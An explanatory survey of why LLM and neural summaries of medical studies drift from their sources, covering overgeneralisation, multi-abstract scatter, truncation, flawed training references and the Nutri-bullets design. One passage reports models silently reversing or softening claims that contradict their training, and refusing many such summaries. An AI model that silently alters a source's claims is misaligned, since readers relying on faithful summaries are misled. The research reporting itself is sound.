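Besides adding or changing facts, a summary can be unfaithful by leaving out details that limit a finding, such as who took part, for how long and at what dose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs for this problem. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

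They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- **Generic claims** drop the limits on who or what a finding covers. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. An LLM called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- **Present-tense claims** turn what happened in a study into what happens in general. Caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat in one trial, and in the summary it "does not".
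- **Recommendations** tell readers what to do when the source only describes a result.

The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts and how many of their summaries contained at least one such claim. The "accuracy" prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
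| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they did not test this. For the 100 full articles, the odds of a broadened conclusion were almost five times as high in the LLM summaries as in summaries specialists wrote for doctors.

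These figures count broader claims, which are not necessarily false. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the claims were justified, and many readers would accept the change from "did not" to "does not" in the coffee example. The dulaglutide summary is more serious, because the conclusion it was based on compared the drug's effect on blood sugar and contained no claim that the drug was safe.

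Word-by-word generation may explain the missing qualifiers. A phrase like "over 26 weeks" is specific to one study, so it is hard to predict from general patterns in language, and the sentence reads well without it. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee notes that human experts also overgeneralise and that models may learn to do so from their writing. Later training may make this worse if the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

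The odds of a broadened conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. That fits the idea that the cautious wording is often the most likely and random choice moves the program away from it. A lower temperature would not fix the banana example, where the unsupported word is the most likely.

A summary that keeps every qualifier may still overstate a study if it relies on the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, an LLM interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section.

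### Newer models with the source in front of them

Outright fabrication has become less common in the larger recent models, at least on narrow tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), hallucinations were rare when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered structured questions about biomedical papers, but more frequent with the smaller GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

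Many recent models also reason, generating working notes before the final answer. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared such models with GPT-4.1 on eight collections of texts, including news, novels and scientific papers. Human raters gave GPT-5 the highest mark for faithfulness, 4.42 out of 5. They gave the lowest, 3.98, to GPT-4.1 when it was prompted to extract important sentences first and then write freely.

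More reasoning did not consistently improve faithfulness scores. As Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's thinking effort, its automatic faithfulness scores fell. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two measures gave conflicting results. On scientific papers, one fell from 0.88 with no thinking to 0.75 with the most, while the other rose from 0.48 to 0.53. Automatic scores are too unreliable to prove that thinking does harm, but they don't support relying on it to prevent unsupported claims.

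The notes a reasoning model writes before its answer can contain errors. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that small reasoning models make more unfaithful statements in their notes than in their answers. Since the model generates its answer from those notes, an error there could lead to more errors in the answer.

A model may also summarise a source unfaithfully when the source conflicts with what the model has learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim, which agreed with what the model had learned in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the documents that agreed but only 66.7% of those that contradicted. When prompted to reason step by step, it faithfully summarised only 10.3% of the contradicting documents.

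Not all of these failures would mislead a reader. On sensitive topics, which included health misinformation, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. The models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts, mostly by softening the claim.

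These rates probably overstate the risk for ordinary abstracts, because few of them contradict established knowledge. The risk is greatest for studies with surprising results, which are often the ones readers most need to hear about.

Extraction by an LLM can also be unfaithful. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude to reproduce a document's conclusion almost word for word, the gap between the two groups of documents grew to 45 percentage points. An extract-first design that uses an LLM to select text should therefore use a program to check that each extracted span occurs in the source.

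Much of the problem comes from the later stages of training, when a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Tulu-3 70B silently reversed 6.2% of conflicting claims on sensitive topics before one such stage and 46.9% after it. When Zahraei and colleagues repeated this stage with a smaller model and marked the faithful summaries of conflicting documents as the preferred answers, the gap in faithfulness fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

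## Key facts scattered across several abstracts

A summary of several studies may need one fact from the start of one abstract and another from the end of the next. Shah and colleagues argue that sequence-to-sequence models do badly on health studies for two reasons. The key facts are scattered in this way, and there are too few summaries to train on. They say that joining the abstracts buries the key facts in a long text and makes a good summary "extremely difficult" to compose.

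Some programs join abstracts end to end, usually with a marker token in between. The summary may then omit a fact, either because the program cut off text that exceeded the model's limit or because the model received the fact but left it out. The model may also attach a detail from one study to another, which can produce a claim that no source supports.

### How much of the text fits

Wallace and colleagues used BART, a Transformer that accepts at most 1,024 tokens. Each of their Cochrane reviews covered ten trials on average, and the average trial abstract had 245 words. An English word takes about 1.3 tokens, so:

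10 × 245 = 2,450 words

2,450 × 1.3 ≈ 3,200 tokens

1,024 ÷ 3,200 ≈ 0.32

BART could therefore process about a third of the text. The problem is worse in BreastCancer, the second dataset Shah and colleagues collected, which comes from a website about food and breast cancer. Each summary draws on about 19 abstracts averaging 327 words each.

| Dataset | Abstracts per summary | Total words | Total tokens (estimate) | Share that fits in 1,024 tokens |
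|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthline | 3.2 | 1,050 | 1,400 | 75% |
| Cochrane reviews (Wallace and colleagues) | 10 | 2,450 | 3,200 | 32% |
| BreastCancer | 18.9 | 6,200 | 8,100 | 13% |

If a program joins ten abstracts and cuts the text at the model's input limit, the model gets only the first three, even if the largest trial is in one of the other seven.

Wallace and colleagues spread the cuts more evenly across the abstracts. Their program included the titles first, then took sentences from each abstract in turn, alternating between the beginnings and the ends, until it reached 1,024 tokens. If the titles take up 200 tokens, each of ten abstracts gets about 80, enough for two or three sentences. Abstracts usually open with the study's purpose and close with its conclusion, so this method tends to keep the researchers' interpretation and lose the numbers in the middle.

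Another version gave priority to large, reliable trials. It ranked each trial by its number of participants multiplied by the estimated probability that it had a low risk of bias, then filled the input from the top of the ranking. This version's ROUGE-L score was 0.267, almost identical to the 0.269 for taking sentences in turn, but ROUGE-L is a poor guide to accuracy.

*Discriminative Marginalized Probabilistic Neural Method for Multi-Document Summarization of Medical Literature* (2022) describes a later system that learned to pick out the critical text from a group of medical documents. The system then combined token probabilities across them to write a single summary.

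### Fitting in the whole text

A model can also process all the abstracts if its designers reduce the computing resources that long inputs require. In *MS²*, DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of doing this on a dataset they built from 20,000 systematic reviews and the 470,000 studies behind them. The model receives a review's research question and the study abstracts, and must generate the review's overall finding. The average review covers 23 studies, totaling 9,400 tokens, and the largest covers 401 studies, but DeYoung and colleagues used at most 25 per review.

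A standard Transformer would need a table of about 88 million weights (9,400 × 9,400) for the average review. In one of the two designs, BART encoded each abstract separately, together with the research question. This takes 23 tables of roughly 400 × 400, or fewer than 4 million weights. Only the part of the network that generates the summary combines the abstracts, so the numbers representing a word in one abstract cannot reflect anything in another.

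The other design, the Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED), takes up to 16,000 tokens as one text. Each token exchanges information with its neighbours in a window of 512 tokens, which requires about 5 million weights. A few tokens have "global attention", which connects them to the whole text and so links the studies. *LED down the rabbit hole* (2022) also gave global attention to important biomedical terms, to connect mentions of them in different abstracts.

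LED did slightly worse than BART on *MS²*, with a ROUGE-L score of 20.3 out of 100 compared with 20.8. Annotators found that 67 of 133 generated summaries agreed with their references on the direction of the treatment's effect. A program that always reported a benefit would have matched 82 references. In 39 cases the reference said the evidence was insufficient, but only 5 of the generated summaries for those cases said so, and 19 reported a benefit.

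Truncation cannot explain most of these errors, because both designs could accept nearly all of the text as input. Studies in the same review also often disagree, which makes the task hard even for a model that uses all the relevant text.

Newer LLMs rarely need to cut abstracts. Gemini 2.0 could accept two million tokens, enough for about 250 sets of BreastCancer abstracts. But according to *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025), a long hospital stay can produce hundreds of notes, and some patient records exceed even Gemini's limit.

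### Facts the model receives but leaves out

Scattered facts matter only when a summary needs several sources. In *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022) measured how many source documents are needed to cover a summary's content. In some popular datasets, one document often covered the whole summary. *Which Information Matters?* (2024) found that the first three documents were frequently the main source of unique information in human-written summaries, regardless of how many documents there were. A model can score well on such data without gathering scattered facts. Healthline's banana summary is harder because it needs at least two of the four abstracts.

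The most direct test of adding documents comes from Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*. They gave five LLMs groups of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents, with 500 groups of each size. The documents were artificial news articles and conversations of about 750 words each. An earlier team had generated them from lists of facts, so the researchers knew what each one contained. The LLMs had to list what the documents said about a subtopic, and another LLM compared their lists with the known facts. This gave two measures:

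coverage = known facts on the subtopic that the summary includes ÷ all known facts on the subtopic

hallucination rate = items in the summary that match no known fact on the subtopic ÷ all items in the summary

Coverage fell as the number of documents rose. When the researchers asked only for facts that several documents shared, coverage dropped by up to 33%, most sharply for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The hallucination rate changed by about 5 percentage points or less for most LLMs, but rose by up to 10 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

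Coverage may have fallen because the summaries were too short, not because the LLMs failed to find the facts. Ten documents contain more facts than two, but the summaries did not grow in proportion. Belem and colleagues, who had asked for concise summaries without saying how many facts to include, link the fall in coverage to this mismatch. Readers miss facts either way, but a developer might fix the problem just by allowing longer summaries.

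The steady hallucination rate is harder to interpret. Rates averaged 20% to 45% for news and 52% to 75% for conversations, mainly because the measure counted much more than fabrication. A true statement about the wrong subtopic counted as a hallucination, as did a repeated or very general one. When the researchers checked more than 700 items by hand, fabrications made up 0% to 9% of each LLM's errors on news.

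However, they checked only summaries of two documents, so fabrication could have become more common with ten documents while the overall rate stayed the same. A larger group of documents also has a longer list of known facts, so a vague item is more likely to match one of them, which could hide an increase in errors.

Another experiment gives clearer grounds for concern. Belem and colleagues asked LLMs about subtopics that fitted the general theme but that none of the documents discussed, like asking what the four banana abstracts report about blood pressure. They told the LLMs to reply "No insights found" in such cases, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still produced a summary about 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44% of the time. This mistake was more common with more documents, although the number made little difference for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these summaries may have contained true statements about other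 subtopics, but a reader who asked about blood pressure could easily mistake them for an answer.

### Tests on medical studies

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 LLMs on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asked whether an outcome, such as stroke prevention, was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The LLMs could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. They received the full text of the relevant studies where it was freely available, and the abstracts of the rest.

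The number of studies had no clear effect on accuracy. Even on questions that relied on a single study, no LLM reached 60%. Accuracy did fall on the longest inputs, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the weakest LLMs did better with abstracts alone, and one gained 24.8 percentage points. The best LLMs usually did better with full texts, which raised DeepSeek R1's accuracy by 4.8 points.

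Part of the length effect may come from splitting long inputs. When the studies exceeded an LLM's input limit, the researchers gave them to it in chunks, and it revised its answer after each one. The LLM that gained 24.8 points could take only 16,000 tokens, so it would have needed chunks for many of the longer inputs.

These results suggest that a large LLM can handle several abstracts at once, and current models are well ahead of the ones tested. But the test used multiple-choice questions, so it could not show what an LLM would leave out of a summary or add to it.

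Belem and colleagues suggest that future systems could summarise each document separately and then combine the summaries. Polzak and colleagues tested a similar approach on medical studies, with mixed results. Their prompt told LLMs to summarise each study and grade its evidence before answering. It helped the five weakest LLMs, but the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, which did best with the ordinary prompt, fell by nearly 20%.

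The other experiment, in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, used about 25 one-sentence claims per topic, each from a different study. The small model Mistral-7B summarised them in four ways. Experts then compared each summary with ten of the original abstracts and rated it from 1 to 5.

| How Mistral-7B received the claims | Words in summary | Coverage | Factuality |
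|---|---|---|---|
| In a plain list | 515 | 3.86 | 3.18 |
| Under headings from an LLM | 354 | 3.25 | 2.62 |
| Under headings that experts had corrected | 301 | 3.81 | 3.27 |
| In expert-corrected groups, summarised in stages | 252 | 3.51 | 2.70 |

The standard errors are between 0.17 and 0.28, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the plain list did about as well as the best of the organised versions, and summarising in stages did worse than both. The model can lose or distort a claim at each stage, and in later stages it cannot check the claim against the original. The poor ratings for the LLM's own headings may have a similar cause, since a heading that groups unrelated claims can lead the model to merge them.

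### Details attached to the wrong study

Suppose a summary of the banana abstracts said that the dopamine in bananas lowers the risk of cardiovascular disease by 11%. One abstract does report dopamine in bananas. The flavonoid review reports an 11% lower risk, but in people who ate the most flavonols. The summary would combine these two findings into a claim that no abstract supports.

This kind of error is easy to miss because a reader who searches the abstracts will find both "dopamine" and the figure. KG(I) would probably catch this example, since no abstract relates dopamine to cardiovascular disease, but it would miss a dose attributed to the wrong trial.

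George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, looked for errors in summaries that each covered eight scientific abstracts. They took 200 questions people had typed into Elicit, a search tool for research papers, and the top eight results for each. Four LLMs wrote summaries that cited a paper for each claim. A checking program then gave GPT-4 each sentence that had a citation, with only the abstracts it cited, and asked whether those abstracts supported the sentence. A real finding would therefore count as unsupported if the summary credited it to the wrong paper.

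The researchers inspected about a hundred of these GPT-4 verdicts. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they reduced the reported error counts by a third.

| LLM | Estimated hallucinations per summary | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Claude 2 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Claude Instant | 1.57 | 1.24 |

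For the revised versions, each LLM rewrote its summary after receiving criticisms of the unsupported sentences. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because all four LLMs date from 2023 or earlier.

The types of error are more useful than the error rates. Some summaries cited two abstracts for a claim that only one supported, or implied a link between two independent findings. Others exaggerated a result or confused a study's purpose with its outcome. For example, one abstract said that researchers had investigated whether certain family doctors could get their patients shorter waiting times, but the summary reported that these doctors could.

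A model can exaggerate a result or mistake a purpose for a finding when it summarises a single abstract, but it can only credit a claim to an extra study when it summarises at least two abstracts. George and Stuhlmüller did not report how common each type of error was or test summaries of single abstracts for comparison. Their study therefore shows that models confuse studies, but not what share of the errors this accounts for.

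Extracting text first may not prevent this confusion. It shortens the input, which should make facts harder to overlook, but it also places passages from different studies side by side without the context that distinguished them.

### Does scatter cause fabrication?

The evidence that scattering facts across abstracts causes omissions is stronger than the evidence that it causes fabrication. An old model could not report text that its program had cut from the input, and Belem and colleagues measured a clear fall in coverage as they added documents. The best evidence for fabrication is that LLMs increasingly answered questions about absent subtopics, though in tests on news and conversations, and that George and Stuhlmüller found cases of confusion, though without a comparison group.

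Scatter also doesn't explain well why the model wrote about walnuts rather than bananas. Shah and colleagues list the abstract on Cavendish bananas first, so if the program joined the abstracts in that order, the word "banana" was near the start of the input and well within any length limit.

The results on the two datasets seem to suggest the opposite. The Transformer's KG(I) was 67% on Healthline, with about three abstracts per summary, and 11% on BreastCancer, with about 19. But BreastCancer also had 104 training summaries instead of 1,522, and its summaries were more than six times as long, so the effect of more abstracts can't be separated from the effects of less training data and longer outputs.

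Truncation could still lead to fabrication indirectly, through training. If truncation removes most of the abstracts behind a reference summary, the summary will contain facts that are missing from the model's input. Training on such pairs teaches the model to produce plausible health claims without a source. This could affect much of the BreastCancer data, because BART's limit would cut seven-eighths of the average input.

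## Too few training summaries, and summaries that go beyond their sources

According to Shah and colleagues, the other reason sequence-to-sequence models do badly on health studies is a shortage of training summaries. PubMed has millions of abstracts, but only someone who understands the studies can summarize them well. With few examples, a model can learn how health summaries usually sound without learning to take their content from the abstracts. More examples may not solve the problem, because experts often include information in their summaries that the abstracts lack.

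### The supply of training summaries

| Dataset | Training pairs | Average length of a reference summary |
|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 104 | 161 words |
| Healthline | 1,522 | 25 words |
| Cochrane reviews (Wallace and colleagues) | 3,619 | 75 words |
| *MS²* | about 16,000 | 61 tokens |

Even *MS²* is small next to the 287,226 pairs of news articles and summaries that See and colleagues used. The Healthline training summaries total about 38,000 words, fewer than most novels.

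DeYoung and colleagues used about 80% of their 20,000 reviews for training. They could not read that many, so they used a program to pick out the sentences in each review's abstract that gave the overall finding. When they checked its choices for the test set, they corrected 1,109 of 4,519 sentences, about a quarter. The program's most common mistake was to confuse the overall finding with the result of a single study or a detailed statistic. Nobody corrected the training set, so it probably contains a similar share of mistakes.

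### Why a model learns the formula first

A network can predict the formulaic words in a health summary while making little use of the abstracts. With few training examples, it also learns these words much more easily than it learns to find the right content in the abstracts.

Suppose 600 (an invented figure) of the 1,522 Healthline summaries contain the words "may help". The network then has 600 examples from which to learn that phrase, while the statement that bananas contain antioxidants might occur only once. To produce an accurate statement about a new food, the network has to learn a general procedure for identifying the food the abstracts have in common, finding what they report about it and ignoring nearly everything else in a thousand words of text. The training pairs don't mark which source sentences the writer used, so the network has to infer this from the finished summaries.

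A large network can also memorise a small training set. Once it has memorised 104 summaries, it can predict their words well while barely using the abstracts. Memorising 200,000 summaries is much harder, so the abstracts become more useful for prediction as the training set grows.

This explanation is plausible, but Shah and colleagues inferred it from the kind of text the models produced. They did not test it by training one model on different numbers of summaries.

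### Signs of too little training

One of the systems they tested, GraphWriter, generates text from a title and a set of relations extracted from the abstracts. Its summaries for four different foods began almost identically:

| Food | Start of GraphWriter's summary |
|---|---|
| Banana | "The type of insoluble fiber found in banana banana may help reduce" |
| Dark chocolate | "The type of insoluble fiber found in powder powder may help prevent" |
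| Pear | "The type of insoluble fiber found in oats oats may help reduce" |
| Whole grain | "The type of insoluble fiber found found that foods may help fight" |

GraphWriter had the extracted relations to work from, so extraction alone did not stop it from falling back on a formula.

Shah and colleagues measured this repetition with a diversity score, the proportion of three-word sequences in a system's summaries that are unique. GraphWriter scored 31% on Healthline, the Transformer that wrote the walnut sentence scored 53%, and Nutri-bullets with constrained fusion scored 90%.

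Word overlap with the reference summaries did little to reveal the problem. On Healthline, the Transformer had a higher Meteor score than Nutri-bullets with constrained fusion, 10.2 compared with 8.7. On BreastCancer, a pointer-generator network of the kind See and colleagues designed scored 14.0, just above the 13.8 for constrained fusion. Yet its summary for oats was gibberish, with passages like "iron of one other selenium could benign high high levels of iron". A text full of words common in such summaries will match many words in any reference, whatever food it is about.

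Another symptom of having too few training summaries is that models write about the wrong food. The pointer-generator network wrote about seaweed when given the banana abstracts, and the Transformer wrote about sweet potatoes when given abstracts on oats. On BreastCancer, a version of Nutri-bullets that selected source text first and then wrote freely made the same kind of error, writing about rice. It described a study of "eight brown rice phenols" and an extract of black rice. Such specific details suggest that the model had memorised a training summary about rice.

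The same design named the right food in all four of the Healthline examples that Shah and colleagues published. Healthline had about fifteen times as many training summaries as BreastCancer, which may be why free generation worked better there. But they published only one BreastCancer example, and that dataset's longer summaries may also explain some of the difference.

### Experts know more than the abstracts contain

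Even if a developer had plenty of training summaries, many would contain statements that a model could not derive from its input. Wallace and colleagues call the conclusions of Cochrane reviews "critical" summaries. The reviewers judge how reliable each trial is, look past "spin" (wording that makes a trial's results seem better than they are) and often pool the numbers from several trials, whereas the model receives only titles and abstracts.

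One of their examples is a review of inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis. The reviewers concluded that the treatment probably improves lung function, but that they could not give a pooled estimate of the benefit, which they learned by trying to combine the trials. An abstract of a single trial would not normally contain such a statement, yet training on this pair makes a model more likely to write one. Training on many such pairs has the same effect as training on truncated abstracts.

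The model's summary of these trials made a stronger claim, that inhaled antibiotics are "effective" against a common lung infection in these patients. It then included two calls for further trials. Calls for more research are so common in Cochrane reviews that a model can add one without using the abstracts.

Wallace and colleagues also trained one version of a model to write the abstracts of about 60,000 trial reports before training it on the Cochrane reviews. The doctor they hired found that 34 of its 100 summaries agreed at least moderately well with the reviewers' conclusions, compared with 40 for the version without this extra training. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the extra data helped.

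The practice data may have had the same fault. To fit BART's input limit, the program kept only sentences from the beginning and end of each trial report, so the model had to write abstracts that reported results from the omitted middle.

### A count of unsupported claims in human summaries

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often human reference summaries go beyond their sources. They used BBC news articles, with the journalist's introductory sentence as the reference summary. Developers remove this sentence and train models to generate it from the rest of the article. Journalists do not write it as a self-contained summary, so it often includes facts that appear nowhere else in the article.

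Three trained annotators read 500 articles, each with the journalist's sentence and the summaries from four models. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three marked at least one word as a hallucination.

| Writer | Added unsupported information | Misrepresented the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Pointer-generator network | 63.3% | 19.9% | 75.3% |
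| Convolutional network | 71.5% | 17.7% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without earlier training on general text | 68.1% | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer with such training | 64.1% | 16.9% | 73.1% |

The models learned from the training summaries to add unsupported information, and they did so slightly less often than the journalists. But they misrepresented the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, so bad training data cannot explain all their errors.

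The models had learned to add background information as the journalists did, but without the knowledge the journalists drew on. More than 90% of the models' additions were false, while the journalists' were presumably true, though Maynez and colleagues did not check them. One article covered the choice of Zac Goldsmith as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's sentence gave the year of the election, which was not in the article. A fifth model, which the annotators did not assess, also added the correct year, 2016, but named the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was standing for Labour.

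The 90% figure may be somewhat too high, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. The general point matters more for health summaries, because an expert who has read the full paper can add the correct dose, but a model that imitates the expert may add one that only sounds right.

### Why more data may not help

The BBC models were trained on 204,045 pairs, about 134 times as many as Healthline provides. A large training set does not prevent unsupported claims if its reference summaries contain many such claims.

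*FEQA* (2020) similarly found that models trained on news summaries that stayed close to the wording of their articles were much more faithful than models trained on the BBC data. Errors that added information were more common in the BBC-trained models, while errors that contradicted the article were more common in the others. Copying probably explains some of the gain in faithfulness, as in the later comparison by Ladhak and colleagues.

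A developer could remove the faulty pairs, but when data are scarce, too few may remain for training. If only 23.1% of the pairs in each dataset were sound, as in the sample of BBC articles, cleaning would leave about 47,000 pairs for BBC, 350 for Healthline and 24 for BreastCancer.

Nobody knows whether the health datasets are that bad, because Shah and colleagues did not report how often Healthline's writers went beyond the abstracts they cited, and BBC introductions are an unusual kind of summary. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several research teams no longer assume reference summaries are perfect, so they now have people compare summaries with their sources.

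Faulty references also distort the scores developers use to choose between models. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) points out that a model gets a lower ROUGE score for leaving out a reference's unsupported claims than for repeating them. A developer who picks the highest-scoring model may therefore pick a less faithful one.

### Summaries without training pairs

Before LLMs, developers usually fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it further on examples of one task. *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* notes that this often takes more examples than are available in medical research. An LLM can do the task from an instruction alone.

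In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked with a late version of GPT-3. They first gave it 100 abstracts of randomised trials published after the model's release, so it could not have learned from them. Three people with medical training checked every summary and judged that most conveyed the key results accurately. Omissions were more common than errors, and most omissions and errors were minor. The most frequent omission was the number of participants, missing from 41 summaries.

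The second test used 50 Cochrane reviews. GPT-3 summarised each trial abstract separately, then used those summaries to answer a question about what the evidence showed. Most of its answers followed from the summaries, but fewer than half agreed with the reviewers' conclusions. GPT-3 reported a treatment benefit in most cases, and Shaib and colleagues suggest that human experts may be more cautious.

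The gap between abstracts and expert conclusions remained, but it affected GPT-3 differently. A model trained on Cochrane conclusions learns to imitate judgements it has no means of making. GPT-3 had no such training for this task, so it left the judgements out and mostly repeated what the trials' authors had written. In more than 70% of its summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched sentences in the input. A summary like this can be faithful to its input and still repeat the authors' spin.

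The second test probably missed some errors, because the raters compared each final answer with GPT-3's short summaries, not the original abstracts, and so could not detect mistakes GPT-3 made in the first stage. In one answer, the steroid dexamethasone is said to have a "greater beneficial effect", including a 19% reduction in the variation of a fetus's heart rate. In the closest matching sentence from the abstracts, the 19% is for a different steroid, betamethasone, and the change is not described as beneficial.

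Newer LLMs also add unsupported claims. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and such claims were the main type of failure for all three models. The models had no training pairs for the task, so scarce or faulty pairs can't be the only cause.

### Does medical training still help?

Developers can still fine-tune an LLM on medical text, but medical models hallucinated more than general ones in the broadest comparison, *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025). It covers seven general models and four medical ones. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

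That study tested medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information, not summarisation. A model can know too little medicine to answer a question but still report an abstract accurately. The models also differed in more than their medical training, since the general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time. The result therefore does not show that medical training itself did harm. *MedHallu* (2025) adds that, when given the relevant facts, general LLMs can be better than medically fine-tuned ones at spotting false medical answers. That task is closer to summarisation, where the facts are in the source.

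Studies of medical summaries give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, compared ROUGE-L scores on *MS²*. A fine-tuned BART scored 0.208, while GPT-4 scored 0.122 with instructions alone and 0.125 with one example. But fine-tuning teaches a model the style of the reference summaries, which can raise ROUGE whether or not the content is right. It also didn't help every model, since LLaMA 2, which is much larger than BART, scored 0.093 after fine-tuning and 0.095 with instructions alone.

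Fine-tuning can keep a weaker model on topic. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, LLaMA 2 generated text unrelated to the patient before fine-tuning and a relevant summary afterwards. Its average ROUGE-L score on ten patient summaries rose from 0.099 to 0.234, though some inaccuracies remained. Stronger general models may not need fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, five commercial LLMs scored higher on automatic metrics than four open models, two of which were medical.

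The best evidence for medical fine-tuning comes from human judges. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, experts compared clinical summaries from GPT-4o with those from a medically fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters. On factuality, they preferred the smaller model 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. These preferences don't measure how many unsupported claims either model made, and current general LLMs are considerably stronger than GPT-4o.

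## Extracting spans and joining them: the Nutri-bullets system

Because Shah and colleagues had so few summaries to train on, they split the task into stages that could be trained mostly on other material. Nutri-bullets first extracts short spans about food and health from the abstracts, then selects a few and joins them into sentences. They also built a second version, in which an ordinary Transformer generates text freely from the selected spans. Comparing the two versions is the most direct way to measure how much of the protection against unfaithful content comes from the writing step.

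### Three probabilities

Call the abstracts X, the extracted spans Z, the selected spans C and the finished summary y. The probability of a summary is then:

P(y|X) = Σ P(y|C) × P(C|Z) × P(Z|X), summed over all possible C and Z

The factors follow the system's steps from right to left. P(Z|X) is the probability of extracting a given set of spans from the abstracts, P(C|Z) is the probability of selecting certain spans from that set in a certain order, and P(y|C) is the probability of writing a given summary from that selection. The sum covers every combination of extracted spans and selection that could produce the same summary. No program could try them all, so in practice the system extracts one set of spans, makes one selection and writes one summary.

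An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model estimates P(y|X) in a single step, and any word of the abstracts can affect any word of the summary. In Nutri-bullets, the writing step depends only on C. If the selected spans omit a dose, the writing step cannot recover it from the abstracts, and anything it adds comes from general language patterns learned in training.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the system with flaxseed. It selects the span "improve heart health by lowering cholesterol and triglycerides" (triglycerides are a type of fat in the blood) and writes that "flaxseed extract may improve heart health" in this way. To follow the example through each stage, take this invented sentence from an abstract:

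*In adults with high cholesterol, flaxseed extract may improve heart health by lowering cholesterol and triglycerides.*

### Extracting the spans

One program tags the foods, nutrients and health conditions in the sentence, and another labels the relations between them. A food can contain a nutrient, and a food, nutrient or condition can increase, decrease, satisfy or control a condition. One relation from the flaxseed sentence is (flaxseed extract, cholesterol, decrease). None of the labels fits a study that found no effect. A later system, described in *Nutribullets Hybrid* (Shah, Yu and colleagues, 2021), filled this gap by adding the label "unclear/insignificant".

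For each relation, the system then looks for the few words that express it. Nobody had marked these words in the abstracts, so Shah and colleagues adapted a method that learns to find them without marked examples. The method comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which trained two networks together on beer reviews. The first network picked some of a review's words, and the second predicted the reviewer's star rating from those words alone. Poor choices led to poor predictions, so the first network learned to pick words that helped predict the rating. For ratings of a beer's appearance, it picked 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that people had labelled as describing appearance.

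In Nutri-bullets, the prediction is the relation label instead of a star rating. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, where z is the extracted span, r is the label, and e_i and e_j are the two entities:

L = L(z, r) + L(z) + L(z, e_i, e_j)

L(z, r) is small when the span is enough to predict the label. If the network gives "decrease" a probability of 0.9 from the span alone, this term is −log 0.9, or 0.11. If the span leaves out "lowering" and the probability falls to 0.3, the term rises to 1.20.

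L(z) favours short, unbroken spans. In the version by Lei and colleagues, each word has a value z_t of 1 if the network picks it and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is:

λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_(t−1)|

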